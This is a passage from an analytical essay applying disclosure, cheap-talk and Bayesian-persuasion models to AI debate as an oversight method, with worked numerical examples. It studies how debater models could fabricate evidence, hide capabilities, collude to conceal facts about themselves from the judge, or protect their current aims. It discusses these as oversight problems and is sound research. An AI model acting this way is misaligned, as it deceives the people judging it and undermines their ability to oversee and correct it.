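Now suppose Bob, who wants a low estimate, also has proof of θ with probability 1/2, independently of Alice. Alice shows values above the judge's estimate after silence, and Bob shows values below it. Whatever θ is, exactly one of them wants to reveal it, and that one has proof half the time. Silence is therefore equally likely at every value of θ, so the judge learns nothing from it and estimates 0.5. The error falls from 0.057 to 1/24, or about 0.042.

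The credulous judge also reads silence as 0.5, so here credulity costs nothing. But this depends on the two sides being evenly matched. If Alice lacks proof with probability a and Bob lacks it with probability b, silence has probability a when θ is above s and b when it is below. For s to be the average value of θ in the silent cases, the two sides must balance:

b × s² = a × (1 − s)², so s = √a / (√a + √b).

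The rational judge's mean squared error is then ab / [3(√a + √b)²], and the credulous judge's is (a + b)/24. Setting b = 1 removes Bob and gives the earlier result. The table applies these formulas to several cases, including one with two allies, who both want a high estimate.

| Who holds proof, and how often | Rational judge reads silence as | Rational judge's error | Credulous judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
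| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Alice 50% | 0.414 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Alice 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Alice 50%, Bob 50% | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Alice 90%, Bob 10% | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| Alice 100%, Bob 100% | (never silent) | 0 | 0 |
| Two allies, 50% each | 0.333 | 0.037 | 0.052 |

In the two rows where Alice always has proof, the rational judge reaches the truth with or without Bob, while the credulous judge needs Bob to reach it. Milgrom and Roberts drew the same contrast.

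When Alice has proof 90% of the time and Bob 10%, the rational judge counts Alice's silence against her, because she would probably have had proof if the value were high. In effect, the judge puts the burden of proof on the better-informed side. The judge's error is less than half what it is with two evenly matched parties, even though the average chance of holding proof is 50% in both cases. The credulous judge gets no benefit from the imbalance.

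The burden of proof is also central to Shin (1998), *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, which compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Shin attributes this to the arbitrator's ability to allocate the burden of proof and so learn from a contest that looks inconclusive. The working-paper version (Shin 1996) attributes it to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more to the arbitrator than the last, which does not happen when the arbitrator investigates alone. The example with θ shows the same pattern. An arbitrator who found the proof unaided half the time would have an error of 0.042. Two evenly matched parties do not reduce that error, but a 90–10 split does.

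The last row of the table is less favourable to debate. Kartik and colleagues point out that two parties who want the same outcome and may hold the same piece of evidence act like one party with a better chance of holding it, in this case 75%. The judge estimates the value at 0.333 when both are silent, and the error is 0.037, lower than with two opponents. In this example, a rational judge always does better with two allies than with two opponents who have the same chance of holding proof, unless that chance is 0 or 1. Either ally may reveal a high value, so high values come out more often and silence becomes a better sign of a low one. The credulous judge does better with opponents, with an error of 0.042 compared with 0.052 for allies. So in this example, making the second party an opponent helps only judges who don't discount silence properly. That is still a strong argument for debate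 if real judges are credulous.

### When competition reduces disclosure

An opponent can also lead each party to share less. Kartik and colleagues prove that if two opposed parties may hold the same evidence and disclosure is free, each discloses strictly less than it would alone. In the evenly matched example, Alice shows a value of 0.45 if she is the only party but hides it if Bob is present. If she were alone, silence would lower the judge's estimate to 0.414. With Bob present, the judge takes silence to mean 0.5, so Alice has less to lose by hiding the value.

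Kartik and colleagues conclude that some judges would prefer to hear one party alone. That can't happen in the evenly matched example, where Bob is as likely as Alice to have proof of the values she now hides, but it can when one party is more likely to hold proof. If Alice holds proof 90% of the time and Bob 10%, her threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.25 when he joins. The judge used to learn values between those two numbers 90% of the time and now learns them only 10% of the time. A judge who cared only about that narrow range would be better off without Bob, although his joining still lowers the average error across all values.

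The effect disappears if the parties hold separate pieces of evidence that are independent given the truth. Kartik and colleagues show that, if disclosure is free, each party then reveals exactly what it would reveal alone. Each party wants its message to leave the judge with the most favourable belief possible, and the same message does this whatever the rival says. The judge still gains from the second party's evidence, but competition doesn't make the first party reveal more.

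Costs change this result. A disclosure cost is anything a party pays to show evidence, such as legal fees or the loss of a trade secret. Kartik and colleagues find that with such a cost, disclosures become substitutes, meaning that a party shows less when its rival reveals more. They give a numerical example:

- The question is whether a claim is true, and the judge starts at 50%. Alice wants the judge's belief to be high and Bob wants it to be low.
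- Each party has evidence with probability 0.8. In 30% of those cases it settles the question. Otherwise it would, on its own, move the judge to 70% or 30%.
- Showing evidence costs 0.36, on a scale where moving the judge from 0% to 100% is worth 1.

Suppose Alice holds the 70% evidence. If she is alone, showing it gives her 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34, and staying silent leaves the judge at about 0.31, so she shows it. Now suppose Bob is also present and discloses as he would alone. If Alice stays silent, she expects the judge to end up at about 0.38 on average after hearing from Bob or noticing his silence, so silence is now better for her. She expects this rise because her own evidence makes her think the claim is 70% likely, so she expects any further evidence to move the judge towards that figure.

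Bob reasons in the same way. In the only equilibrium, each party shows its evidence only if it settles the question in that party's favour. The judge's mean squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.1864 in the best equilibrium with one party. An opponent can therefore hurt the judge, though in this example the error rises by only about 2%. Raising the disclosure cost can help. At 0.38, there is an equilibrium with two parties in which the judge does as well as with one.

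Penalties for concealing evidence have the opposite effect. In January 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A party that risks such a penalty will sometimes reveal evidence that leaves the judge with a less favorable view than silence would. When the party is indifferent between revealing and hiding its evidence, it expects a rival's evidence to lower the judge's view towards the truth, which makes hiding less attractive. Each party therefore reveals more when the other does, and an additional party always helps the judge. The same incentives apply to the first speaker when the parties take turns, as debaters do.

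In AI debate, penalising debaters for long arguments would create a disclosure cost, and penalising them for omissions discovered after the verdict would create a concealment cost. These results suggest that when a debater faces an opponent, penalising omissions works better than penalising length. However, they assume that a party's payoff rises in proportion to the judge's belief. The vote shares that Kenton and colleagues used as rewards may come close to this, but a reward that depends only on who wins does not. Kartik and colleagues caution that their results on costs may not hold for such payoffs.

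## What ties the debaters' words to the truth?

In a disclosure game, everything a party shows is genuine. Most of what AI debaters write has no such guarantee, because a language model can produce any sentence, true or false. There is a short proof that debate can't work if the judge has only such statements to rely on.

### A coin that nobody shows

Make four assumptions:

1. The judge sees only the debaters' messages.
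2. The debaters can send any message, whatever the truth is.
3. Alice has to defend the claim and Bob has to attack it.
4. Each debater cares only about winning.

The judge follows some rule that gives Alice a probability of winning for each possible exchange. The truth affects neither this rule, nor the messages the debaters can send, nor their rewards. They therefore play the same zero-sum game whether the claim is true or false. A zero-sum game has a single value, v, so with optimal play

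Pr(Alice wins | the claim is true) = Pr(Alice wins | the claim is false) = v.

The verdict carries no information about whether the claim is true. If the claim has a prior probability p of being true and the judge rules it true with probability v, the judge is right with probability vp + (1 − v)(1 − p). This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so the judge would do at least as well by ignoring the debate and choosing whichever answer the prior favors.

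Irving and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads because nobody ever reveals the coin. If the coin had landed tails, Alice could still describe it as heads in exactly the same words. Extra rounds and sharper questions don't help, because they only change the judge's rule. A debater might give itself away by lying clumsily, but training it to win would teach it to stop.

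*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for competitive debate between language models. The paper presents this result as a worst case, and suggests that the debaters had reached a better equilibrium in experiments where debate helped the judge. Under the four assumptions, no equilibrium is better, because Alice wins with probability v in every equilibrium. If debate helps in an experiment, either one of the assumptions is false there or the debaters are not playing optimally.

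Consultancy fails in the same way. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk is always uninformative if there are two possible actions and a lone adviser wants the same one whatever the truth is. Adding an opponent doesn't make the talk informative.

### Debaters who choose their own answers

The original protocol doesn't assign sides, so both debaters may say "heads". Let w(x, y) be Alice's chance of winning when she answers x and Bob answers y, including the effect of any debate that follows. For honesty to be strictly the best choice for both debaters, four conditions must hold:

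- If the coin landed heads, Bob must lose by switching to tails: w(H, H) < w(H, T).
- If it landed tails, Alice must lose by switching to heads: w(H, T) < w(T, T).
- If it landed tails, Bob must lose by switching to heads: w(T, T) < w(T, H).
- If it landed heads, Alice must lose by switching to tails: w(T, H) < w(H, H).

Together, these conditions imply that w(H, H) is less than itself, which is impossible. If we require only that lying never does better than honesty, all four numbers must be equal. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium only if the answers have no effect on who wins.

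For example, the judge could pick the winner at random and believe whatever answer the debaters agree on. If both are honest, the judge learns how the coin landed. But they would earn the same reward if they both always named the wrong side, or both always said "heads". A model might be honest anyway because of its earlier training, but the debate would give it no incentive to stay honest.

Rewarding both debaters for agreeing would make honesty strictly best for each as long as the other is honest. But the game would no longer be zero-sum, and it would be just as stable for both to always say "heads".

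### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth.

Suppose a traveller's ideal budget is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000. A travel agent knows the ideal figure but wants the traveller to spend $1,000 more than that. Each of them suffers a loss proportional to the square of the gap between what the traveller spends and what they want spent. In the most informative equilibrium, the agent says only whether the ideal budget is above or below $3,000, and the traveller spends $6,500 if it is above and $1,500 if it is below. When the ideal is exactly $3,000, the agent wants the traveller to spend $4,000, which is halfway between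 $1,500 and $6,500, so the agent has no reason to shift the boundary. If the agent instead wanted the traveller to spend $2,500 more than the ideal, the agent could convey nothing about the ideal budget.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that several advisers can do better when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose Alice wants the trip to cost more than the traveller does but agrees about its length, while Bob wants it to be longer but agrees about its cost. The traveller can ask Alice about the length and Bob about the cost, and neither has a reason to lie. Chakraborty and Harbaugh study how even one heavily biased expert can be informative. For example, a salesperson who earns the same commission on two cameras can credibly say which one suits a customer better.

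These escapes depend on some shared interest between the speaker and the listener. Debaters who want opposite verdicts on a single yes-or-no claim, and care about nothing else, have no such interest.

### Something the judge can check

In the proof models, the judge also looks at the question. If Alice claims that 15 is prime, the judge can divide it by 3. Alice can say whatever she likes, as in cheap talk, but whether she wins with a given claim depends on the facts.

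When a question calls for human judgement, the oracle ties the debaters' words to the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. No protocol could achieve this with messages alone, because lying would be rewarded as well as honesty. In Li and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Bob can lead the judge to a flawed sub-claim that a person can recognise as flawed.

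This only works for facts that the judge or the oracle has access to. If neither has seen how a coin landed, someone has to supply hard evidence, such as a photograph that the judge knows is genuine.

Evidence can tie a debate to the truth even when no single piece of it proves anything. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models debates in which the true state of the world determines which arguments each debater has available. In one example, a politician listens to two economists who can cite real cases. Both can find some, but the one who is right will generally have more. Suppose that economist has ten suitable cases and the other has three. The politician learns nothing by asking each for one case, but can tell who is right by asking each for five, because only one of them has that many.

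An AI system's abilities can also serve as hard evidence. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026; funded by an Alignment Project grant) assumes that a system can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more capable. A debater that points out the flaw in a proof has therefore shown that it can find the flaw, while one that reports no flaw may have missed it or may be hiding it.

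### Making lies expensive

A debater might also be able to lie, but at a cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case on a continuum between cheap talk, where lying costs nothing, and disclosure, where lying is impossible.

*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies a case between these extremes, in which two opposed parties both know the true value of some quantity. The judge should side with Alice if the value is above zero and with Bob if it is below. Each party loses more the further its report is from the truth. Suppose that winning adds 9 to a party's payoff and a lie subtracts the square of its size, so no lie of more than 3 units can be profitable. If the true value is 4, Bob can't profitably report anything below 1, and the judge correctly sides with Alice. If the true value is 1, Bob can profitably report −1. Such losses therefore protect the judge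 when the true value is far from zero but not when it is close to zero.

In the close cases, Vaccari finds that each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When the reports conflict, the judge knows that the truth lies somewhere between them. If the parties are evenly matched, the judge sides with whoever makes the more extreme report. When the cost of lying rises faster than the size of the lie, as it does here, large lies are more common than small ones. There are also equilibria in which the judge always decides correctly, but they require the judge to hold the odd belief that a party making an unexpected report is deliberately hurting itself.

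Training would have to penalize an AI debater for lying, and someone would have to discover the lie first. Lies can be discovered in forecasts and in claims that the developer audits at random. If the developer audits one debate in 50, the penalty must be more than 50 times the reward for winning to deter every lie. No penalty can deter lies about a coin that stays hidden forever.

### Committing to a test

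Frechette (2017) sorts the economists' models by whether the judge can verify messages and whether a party commits in advance to how it will report. Cheap talk has neither safeguard, disclosure has only verification, and Bayesian persuasion has only commitment.

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the results in full.

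A completely accurate investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge's belief is

Pr(guilty | incriminated) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

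The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption convicts. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% of all defendants are guilty.

The judge reasons correctly. Bayesian beliefs have to average out to the prior, and the judge's do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But the investigation doesn't help the judge, who gets 70 cases out of 100 right and would do just as well by acquitting everyone without any evidence.

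A stricter standard of proof would force the prosecutor to provide better evidence. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure, the investigation could incriminate only about 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor must report the result and can't distort it, and this assumption is essential. If the prosecutor could rewrite the report after seeing it, the prosecutor would always write "guilty", and the judge would ignore the report and acquit everyone.

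### Adding a defence lawyer

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal and can also commission tests. A defence lawyer working alone would commission none, because the judge acquits by default. When both sides can commission tests, the only equilibrium reveals the truth in every case.

| Who commissions tests | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Judge is right |
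|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Defence only | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Prosecutor only | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Both | 30 | 0 | 100% |

If the tests so far leave the judge 60% sure of guilt and ready to convict, the defence gains by commissioning another test that identifies the innocent. If they leave the judge 40% sure and ready to acquit, the prosecutor gains from a test that clears one defendant in five, all of them innocent, because this raises the probability of guilt among the rest to 50%. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one side wants another test. The lawyers' interests are as opposed as those of the debaters arguing about the coin, but the test results the judge sees depend on the truth.

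More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full revelation is the only equilibrium if the parties' payoffs sum to zero and at least one party's payoff is not a straight-line function of the judge's belief. They consider only equilibria in which the parties don't randomise.

The condition on payoffs matters when designing rewards. If a debater's reward equals the judge's belief, further tests don't change its average reward, because the belief averages to the prior. Any amount of revelation, including none, is then an equilibrium. The vote shares that Kenton and colleagues used as rewards in 2026 would have this property if the judge's votes split in proportion to its belief. A reward that depends only on who wins gives the debaters a reason to keep testing.

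Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that adding parties, or making their interests more opposed, tends to increase the information revealed and never makes the set of equilibria less informative overall. Four assumptions are necessary for their main results:

1. Tests are free, and each party can commission any test it likes.
2. Each party can aim its tests at whatever the other side's tests leave open.
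3. The parties have no private information when they choose their tests.
4. The judge takes in every result at no cost, so no party can drown out another's evidence.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, show how much depends on the last assumption. They compare replies that add new information with replies that make an opponent's evidence harder to interpret, for example by casting doubt on its source. With zero-sum payoffs, debates reveal the truth if the second speaker can only add information. If the second speaker can only obscure information, debates reveal nothing, whatever the audience believed beforehand. The first speaker can't prevent this by disclosing more, because the second can obscure whatever the first reveals.

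Shared interests also weaken the result. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a trial could reveal whether the CIA uses torture, and terrorists could use this information to train their members. Both lawyers want to avoid this. If they care only a little, the trial still reveals everything, but if they care enough, neither lawyer reveals anything. Two copies of the same AI model might similarly share an interest in hiding something about themselves from the judge, even though only one can win.

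Wu and Ye tested the theory in a laboratory with human participants (*Competition in Persuasion*). With one sender, senders used noisy tests and receivers followed their suggestions, which strongly supported Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Two competing senders who moved in turn revealed more in total, and the first used the noisy test less than a lone sender did.

### Which of these ties do AI debates have?

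The most common tie is a quotation checked against the source text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters can read a story that the judge can't see. A program checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels those that do as verified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses a similar system and tells the judge not to trust unverified quotations.

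This makes quotations hard evidence. The 2024 debaters were also told to point out when an opponent offered no quotations, which encourages the judge to count the omission against that opponent, as unravelling requires.

But the program checks only that the words appear in the story. If the story says "Nobody believed that Mara took the money", a debater could quote "Mara took the money" and the quotation would pass. The debater's explanation of what a quotation means is still cheap talk, and the opponent has to supply the missing context.

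According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy in experiments where a passage is hidden from the judge, while the gains in mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning have been smaller. This fits the idea that verified quotations account for much of debate's advantage, but doesn't prove it, because judges who haven't read the passage also have more to learn from a debate.

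A citation is a weaker tie to the truth than a quotation from an agreed text, because a working link shows that someone published a statement, but not that the statement is true. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters can highlight evidence from reference sources and give web addresses, and the judge's instructions include assessing how credible the sources are.

Runnable code is a stronger tie if the judge's side runs it. If Bob says Alice's program gives the wrong output for a certain input, the judge can run the program on that input to check. As in the proof models, the debaters only have to tell the judge where to look.

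Current models sometimes inform the judge just because they are prompted to. Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of language models debate whether an answer contained an error. Models told to win often fabricated evidence or overstated their confidence. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 as debaters, these competitive debates scored 57 out of 100 on a measure of error detection, while debates between models told to cooperate scored 86, even without quotation checks. However, these models were following instructions and had not been trained with rewards for winning. The argument about the coin suggests that such training would remove any helpfulness that makes a debater win less often.

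An AI debater can commit to a test only with outside help. It could name a program to run, a search to make or a question to put to a person, and the developer's software could carry out the test and show the judge the result, whatever it was. The software would then play the role that the law plays in the prosecutor example. But if the debater has already run the program privately, or can predict the output, it will pick a test it knows will come out in its favour, and the judge will again see selected evidence. Developers could reduce this problem by making debaters name their tests before they see the material.

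The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. In the model of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a party announces a test, but with some probability it can replace the result with a message of its choice, and the judge can't tell whether it has. Suppose the prosecutor reports the real result with probability x and otherwise always reports "guilty". Even with a perfect test, the prosecutor then reports 70(1 − x) innocent defendants as guilty, along with the 30 who are. The judge convicts only if the innocent don't outnumber the guilty among those reported guilty, which requires x to be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Above that level, the prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted by choosing a more accurate test to make up for the false reports. Below it, the judge acquits everyone, even if the test is perfect.

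## What does each model assume about the judge?

The proof models assume that the judge follows a fixed procedure, and the persuasion models assume that the judge is a Bayesian reasoner. Human judges differ from both, so neither theory's guarantees automatically apply to them.

### A judge that only checks

The judge in the interactive proof model has no prior, so it doesn't consider any claim unlikely before the debate begins. Soundness requires an opponent who is trying to win, but the judge would follow the same steps even if it knew nothing about the debaters' rewards.

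An advantage of the proof model is that completeness and soundness hold for each question separately. The judge also doesn't use a prior, so a bad one can't mislead it. In persuasion models, results usually hold on average, and only if the judge's prior is right.

But this judge can't infer anything from silence and can only follow a rule that penalises it. In the halving debate, Alice loses if she fails to state a midpoint, which is fair because an honest Alice can always work it out. The same rule would be unfair in a dispute about hidden facts, where an honest party may have no proof. A fixed penalty for silence is therefore safe only if the honest side is sure to have an answer, much as unravelling requires a party that is known to hold the evidence.

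The PSPACE theorem also lets the designer choose the judge. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE "we can choose a polynomial time judge" under which optimal play solves it. For Go, the judge has to check that the players followed the rules and count the score. Not every polynomial-time judge works. If the judge favours whoever writes the longer statement, optimal play just produces long statements. Developers can instruct, train and select human judges, but they can't freely choose the algorithm by which a person reaches a verdict.

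### When people are wrong

Doubly-efficient debate narrows this gap because the designer writes the procedure and people serve only as its oracle, answering the questions in it. The right answer to a task is defined as what the procedure would output if people answered every question. An honest debater follows the procedure and predicts people's answers faithfully.

Under this definition, people cannot be wrong. Suppose that readers reliably approve a harmful contract clause. An honest Alice reports that they would approve it, and Bob loses if he objects. The harmful clause stays in, even though the protocol has worked as the theorem guarantees. Similarly, a judge who firmly believed that 15 is prime would accept a count of 7 primes up to 16 and reject the correct count of 6.

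Random errors are easier to handle because asking more people cancels them out. If each reader independently has a 60% chance of spotting the harmful clause, a majority of 101 readers will spot it about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will miss it about 98% of the time, so adding readers makes the group more likely to repeat an error that most of them share.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, expresses this with a function

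H: X → ΔY

which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y. A second component, M, is the procedure that consults people. It covers matters such as when to ask them, whether they see counterarguments and how they are trained. The safety argument then assumes that M(H), the procedure run with real human answers, is safe. M can see through noise by sampling enough answers. For systematic errors, the designer has to build M so that its output is still safe when people are predictably wrong, because the debate protocol can only reproduce what M(H) would have concluded. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

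Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. They suggest studying errors on an arbitrary but limited set of questions, or arbitrary errors on a random set. They expect the oracle to be flawed in practice, partly because developers usually train a reward model on a limited number of examples to imitate human judgement.

The robustness condition that Chen, Kalai and Xi used for single-prover proofs partly addresses human error, because a robust task still gives the right result if people are wrong about a small enough fraction of the questions. But errors may not stay that rare when Alice writes the solution herself. If she knows that readers miss a certain kind of mistake, she can write a plan in which many steps depend on readers missing it.

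### A judge who knows the game

The judge in a persuasion game has to know much more than the judge in an interactive proof. It starts with the correct prior and knows what each debater wants, what evidence might exist and how likely each debater is to hold it. In equilibrium, it also knows how the debaters choose what to show, and it picks the best response given all of this.

An experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, shows how much this knowledge matters. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball carries a letter from A to D, and 45% of the balls in a red urn are As, compared with 10% in a yellow one. A sender sees the colour of the urn, draws some balls and shows one of them to a receiver, who estimates how likely the urn is to be red. The sender earns more when the receiver's estimate is higher, whatever the urn's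 colour.

Suppose the receiver sees an A. If senders always show their best ball, the correct answer depends on how many balls the sender drew.

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least one A, red urn | Chance of at least one A, yellow urn | Correct belief that the urn is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

The receiver sees the same ball in every row, but the ball is fairly strong evidence in the first row and worthless in the last. Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had drawn, but they point out that people outside the laboratory often lack this information. Likewise, a judge in an AI debate who can't read the underlying story doesn't know how many quotations a debater had to choose from.

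### Each judge with the other's problem

The persuasion-model judge is no help in explaining why anyone would need a debate about prime numbers. Bayesian probabilities have to respect logic. If the evidence E entails the conclusion C, there is no possible case in which E is true and C is false, so

Pr(C | E) = 1.

The definition of a prime number entails that there are 6 primes up to 16. A Bayesian judge is therefore certain of this before Alice says anything, and can't learn anything from the debate. The same would be true for the number of primes up to 2^100.

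Standard persuasion models assume that the judge can work out everything that follows from the facts they have. Philosophers call the difficulty with this assumption the problem of logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who fully followed the theory of personal probability would have to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The problem is serious for AI debate because people often have all the relevant facts in front of them, such as a contract, a program or a proof, and can't work out what follows from them.

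Making the judge less rational in the usual ways doesn't solve the problem. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe several models of biased updating. In one, due to the economist David Grether, the judge raises the prior to a power α and the likelihood of the evidence to a power β:

new belief ∝ (likelihood)^β × (prior)^α

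If β is 1/2, the judge underreacts to evidence. The passport email, which was four times as likely if the passport would arrive in time, would move this judge from 50% to 67% instead of 80%. But a wrong count of the primes, such as 7, is logically impossible, so its likelihood is zero. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even this biased judge knows the right count.

A modeller could instead treat the number of primes up to 16 as unknown, like the result of a coin toss, and give the judge a prior over it. The judge would then have to estimate how likely Alice would be to make the same argument if there were 7. Bayesian theory offers no guidance on this, because no possible world has 7 primes up to 16.

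The proof-model judge also can't work out how the coin landed if nobody shows it. More computing power doesn't help, because the result doesn't follow from anything the judge has seen. A persuasion-model judge who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time can guess heads and be right 70% of the time. This judge can also learn from a debater's silence if that debater might have had a photograph of the coin.

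Many real questions combine both difficulties. Deciding whether to sign a long contract means working out what its clauses imply together, and it may also depend on what the other side knows but hasn't mentioned.

### Deciding in advance or after the evidence

In the examples so far, the judge in the persuasion model hears the evidence and then does whatever seems best. A judge could also commit to a rule before the debaters speak and follow it even when another verdict later looks better. In general, commitment can't hurt a judge who chooses the rule well, because the judge could always commit to what it would have done anyway.

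Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, identify a class of cases in which commitment doesn't help either. The journal version, *Evidence games* (2017), states the same equivalence. Their example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth on a scale from 0 to 120:

- With probability 50%, the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average.
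- With probability 25%, the professor has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90.
- With probability 25%, the professor has bad news, such as a rejection, and is worth 30.

If the dean decides after seeing the evidence, professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the silent professors include some worth 60 and some worth 30. The dean pays all the silent professors their average, 50.

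Suppose the dean can announce binding salaries in advance. To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean must pay at least as much for bad news as for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more would move salaries further from what the professors are worth. The dean therefore does best by paying both groups 50. These are the same salaries the dean would set by deciding afterwards.

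Hart and colleagues prove that this holds whenever four conditions are met:

1. The informed party can show all its evidence or hide some of it, but can't forge any.
2. It always wants a higher reward, whatever evidence it holds.
3. Whatever the judge believes, there is one best reward, and rewards further from it on either side are steadily worse.
4. Telling the whole truth has a slight advantage, so a party that would earn the same either way reveals everything, and there is always a tiny chance that it does so regardless.

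The fourth condition rules out some odd equilibria. In one, nobody shows any evidence because the dean would suspect that anyone showing good news was hiding bad news.

In the United States, the right to remain silent means that a court may not hold a defendant's silence against them. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from silence, because a court following the best rule it could commit to would draw the same inferences as a Bayesian court that decides after seeing the evidence. In the salary example, a dean who promised to draw no conclusions from silence would pay silent professors 60, and the mean squared error would rise from 150 to 225.

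Commitment does help if the second condition fails. In another example, half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad news and are worth 30, but they want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. A dean who sets salaries afterwards learns nothing, because professors with bad news stay silent, and pays everyone 45. A dean who commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence learns the truth, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. This overpays the professors without evidence by 15, but without commitment every salary is off by 15. The promise must be binding, because a dean free to reconsider would pay silent professors 60, and those with bad news would then stay silent too. An AI debater that wants to protect its current aims as well as win might also break the second condition.

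The theorem covers one informed party, so it doesn't settle what happens with two debaters. It also assumes the reward can take any value. For yes-or-no decisions, Hart and colleagues cite Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, who had shown that the best rule a judge could commit to can also arise as an equilibrium without commitment. That result is weaker because other equilibria may be worse for the judge.

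A reward model that stays fixed during training resembles a judge who has committed to a rule, because the debaters learn to do well under a rule that can't be revised after a debate. Irving and colleagues proposed using such models to judge most debates because human time is expensive, and Kenton and colleagues' judge also stayed fixed while the debaters trained. But the fixed rule may not be a good one. Developers usually fit reward models to verdicts that people reached after reading the arguments, so the model reproduces those people's habits, including any tendency to infer too little from silence. If developers keep collecting new verdicts and retraining the model as the debaters change, the process is more like a judge who decides after seeing the debate. Even then, it approaches the equilibrium in the theorem only if the people supplying the verdicts draw the right inferences.

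### How people read silence and selected evidence

Experiments suggest that people only partly draw these inferences. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the simplest disclosure game, in which a sender with one private fact decides whether to reveal it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes this to receivers not asking what silence implies about the sender's information.

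Farina and colleagues replicated the finding in a setting that also allowed selection. They recruited 414 students in New York and ran six versions of the urn game. The sender could show at most one ball or at most three, and drew either that same number of balls, 10 balls or 50 balls. Participants played 30 rounds, and after each one they learned the urn's colour and which balls the sender had drawn. The analysis used only the last 15 rounds.

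Even with this feedback, receivers in all six versions overestimated the chance of a red urn, by 5 to 12 percentage points on average compared with the best possible response to what the senders actually did. The errors varied with the kind of message.

| What the receiver saw | Sender could show one ball | Sender could show three balls |
|---|---|---|
| Every ball drawn | 5 points too high | 3 points too low |
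| No balls | 10 points too high | 15 points too high |
| The maximum number, chosen from 10 | 12 points too high | 5 points too high |
| The maximum number, chosen from 50 | 10 points too high | 11 points too high |

So people made errors of similar size when a sender hid evidence and when a sender showed only the best of it. The second error, called selection neglect, did more damage overall because people had more chances to make it. Senders who drew 10 or 50 balls almost always had something good to show, so they rarely stayed silent. Similarly, a debater with a long document to quote from will almost always have something good to show.

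Receivers adjusted for the number of balls the sender had drawn, but not enough. Those who saw a single A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had drawn 50. Farina and colleagues show that this pattern fits a simple model in which some receivers reason correctly and the rest take what they see at face value and ignore what they don't see.

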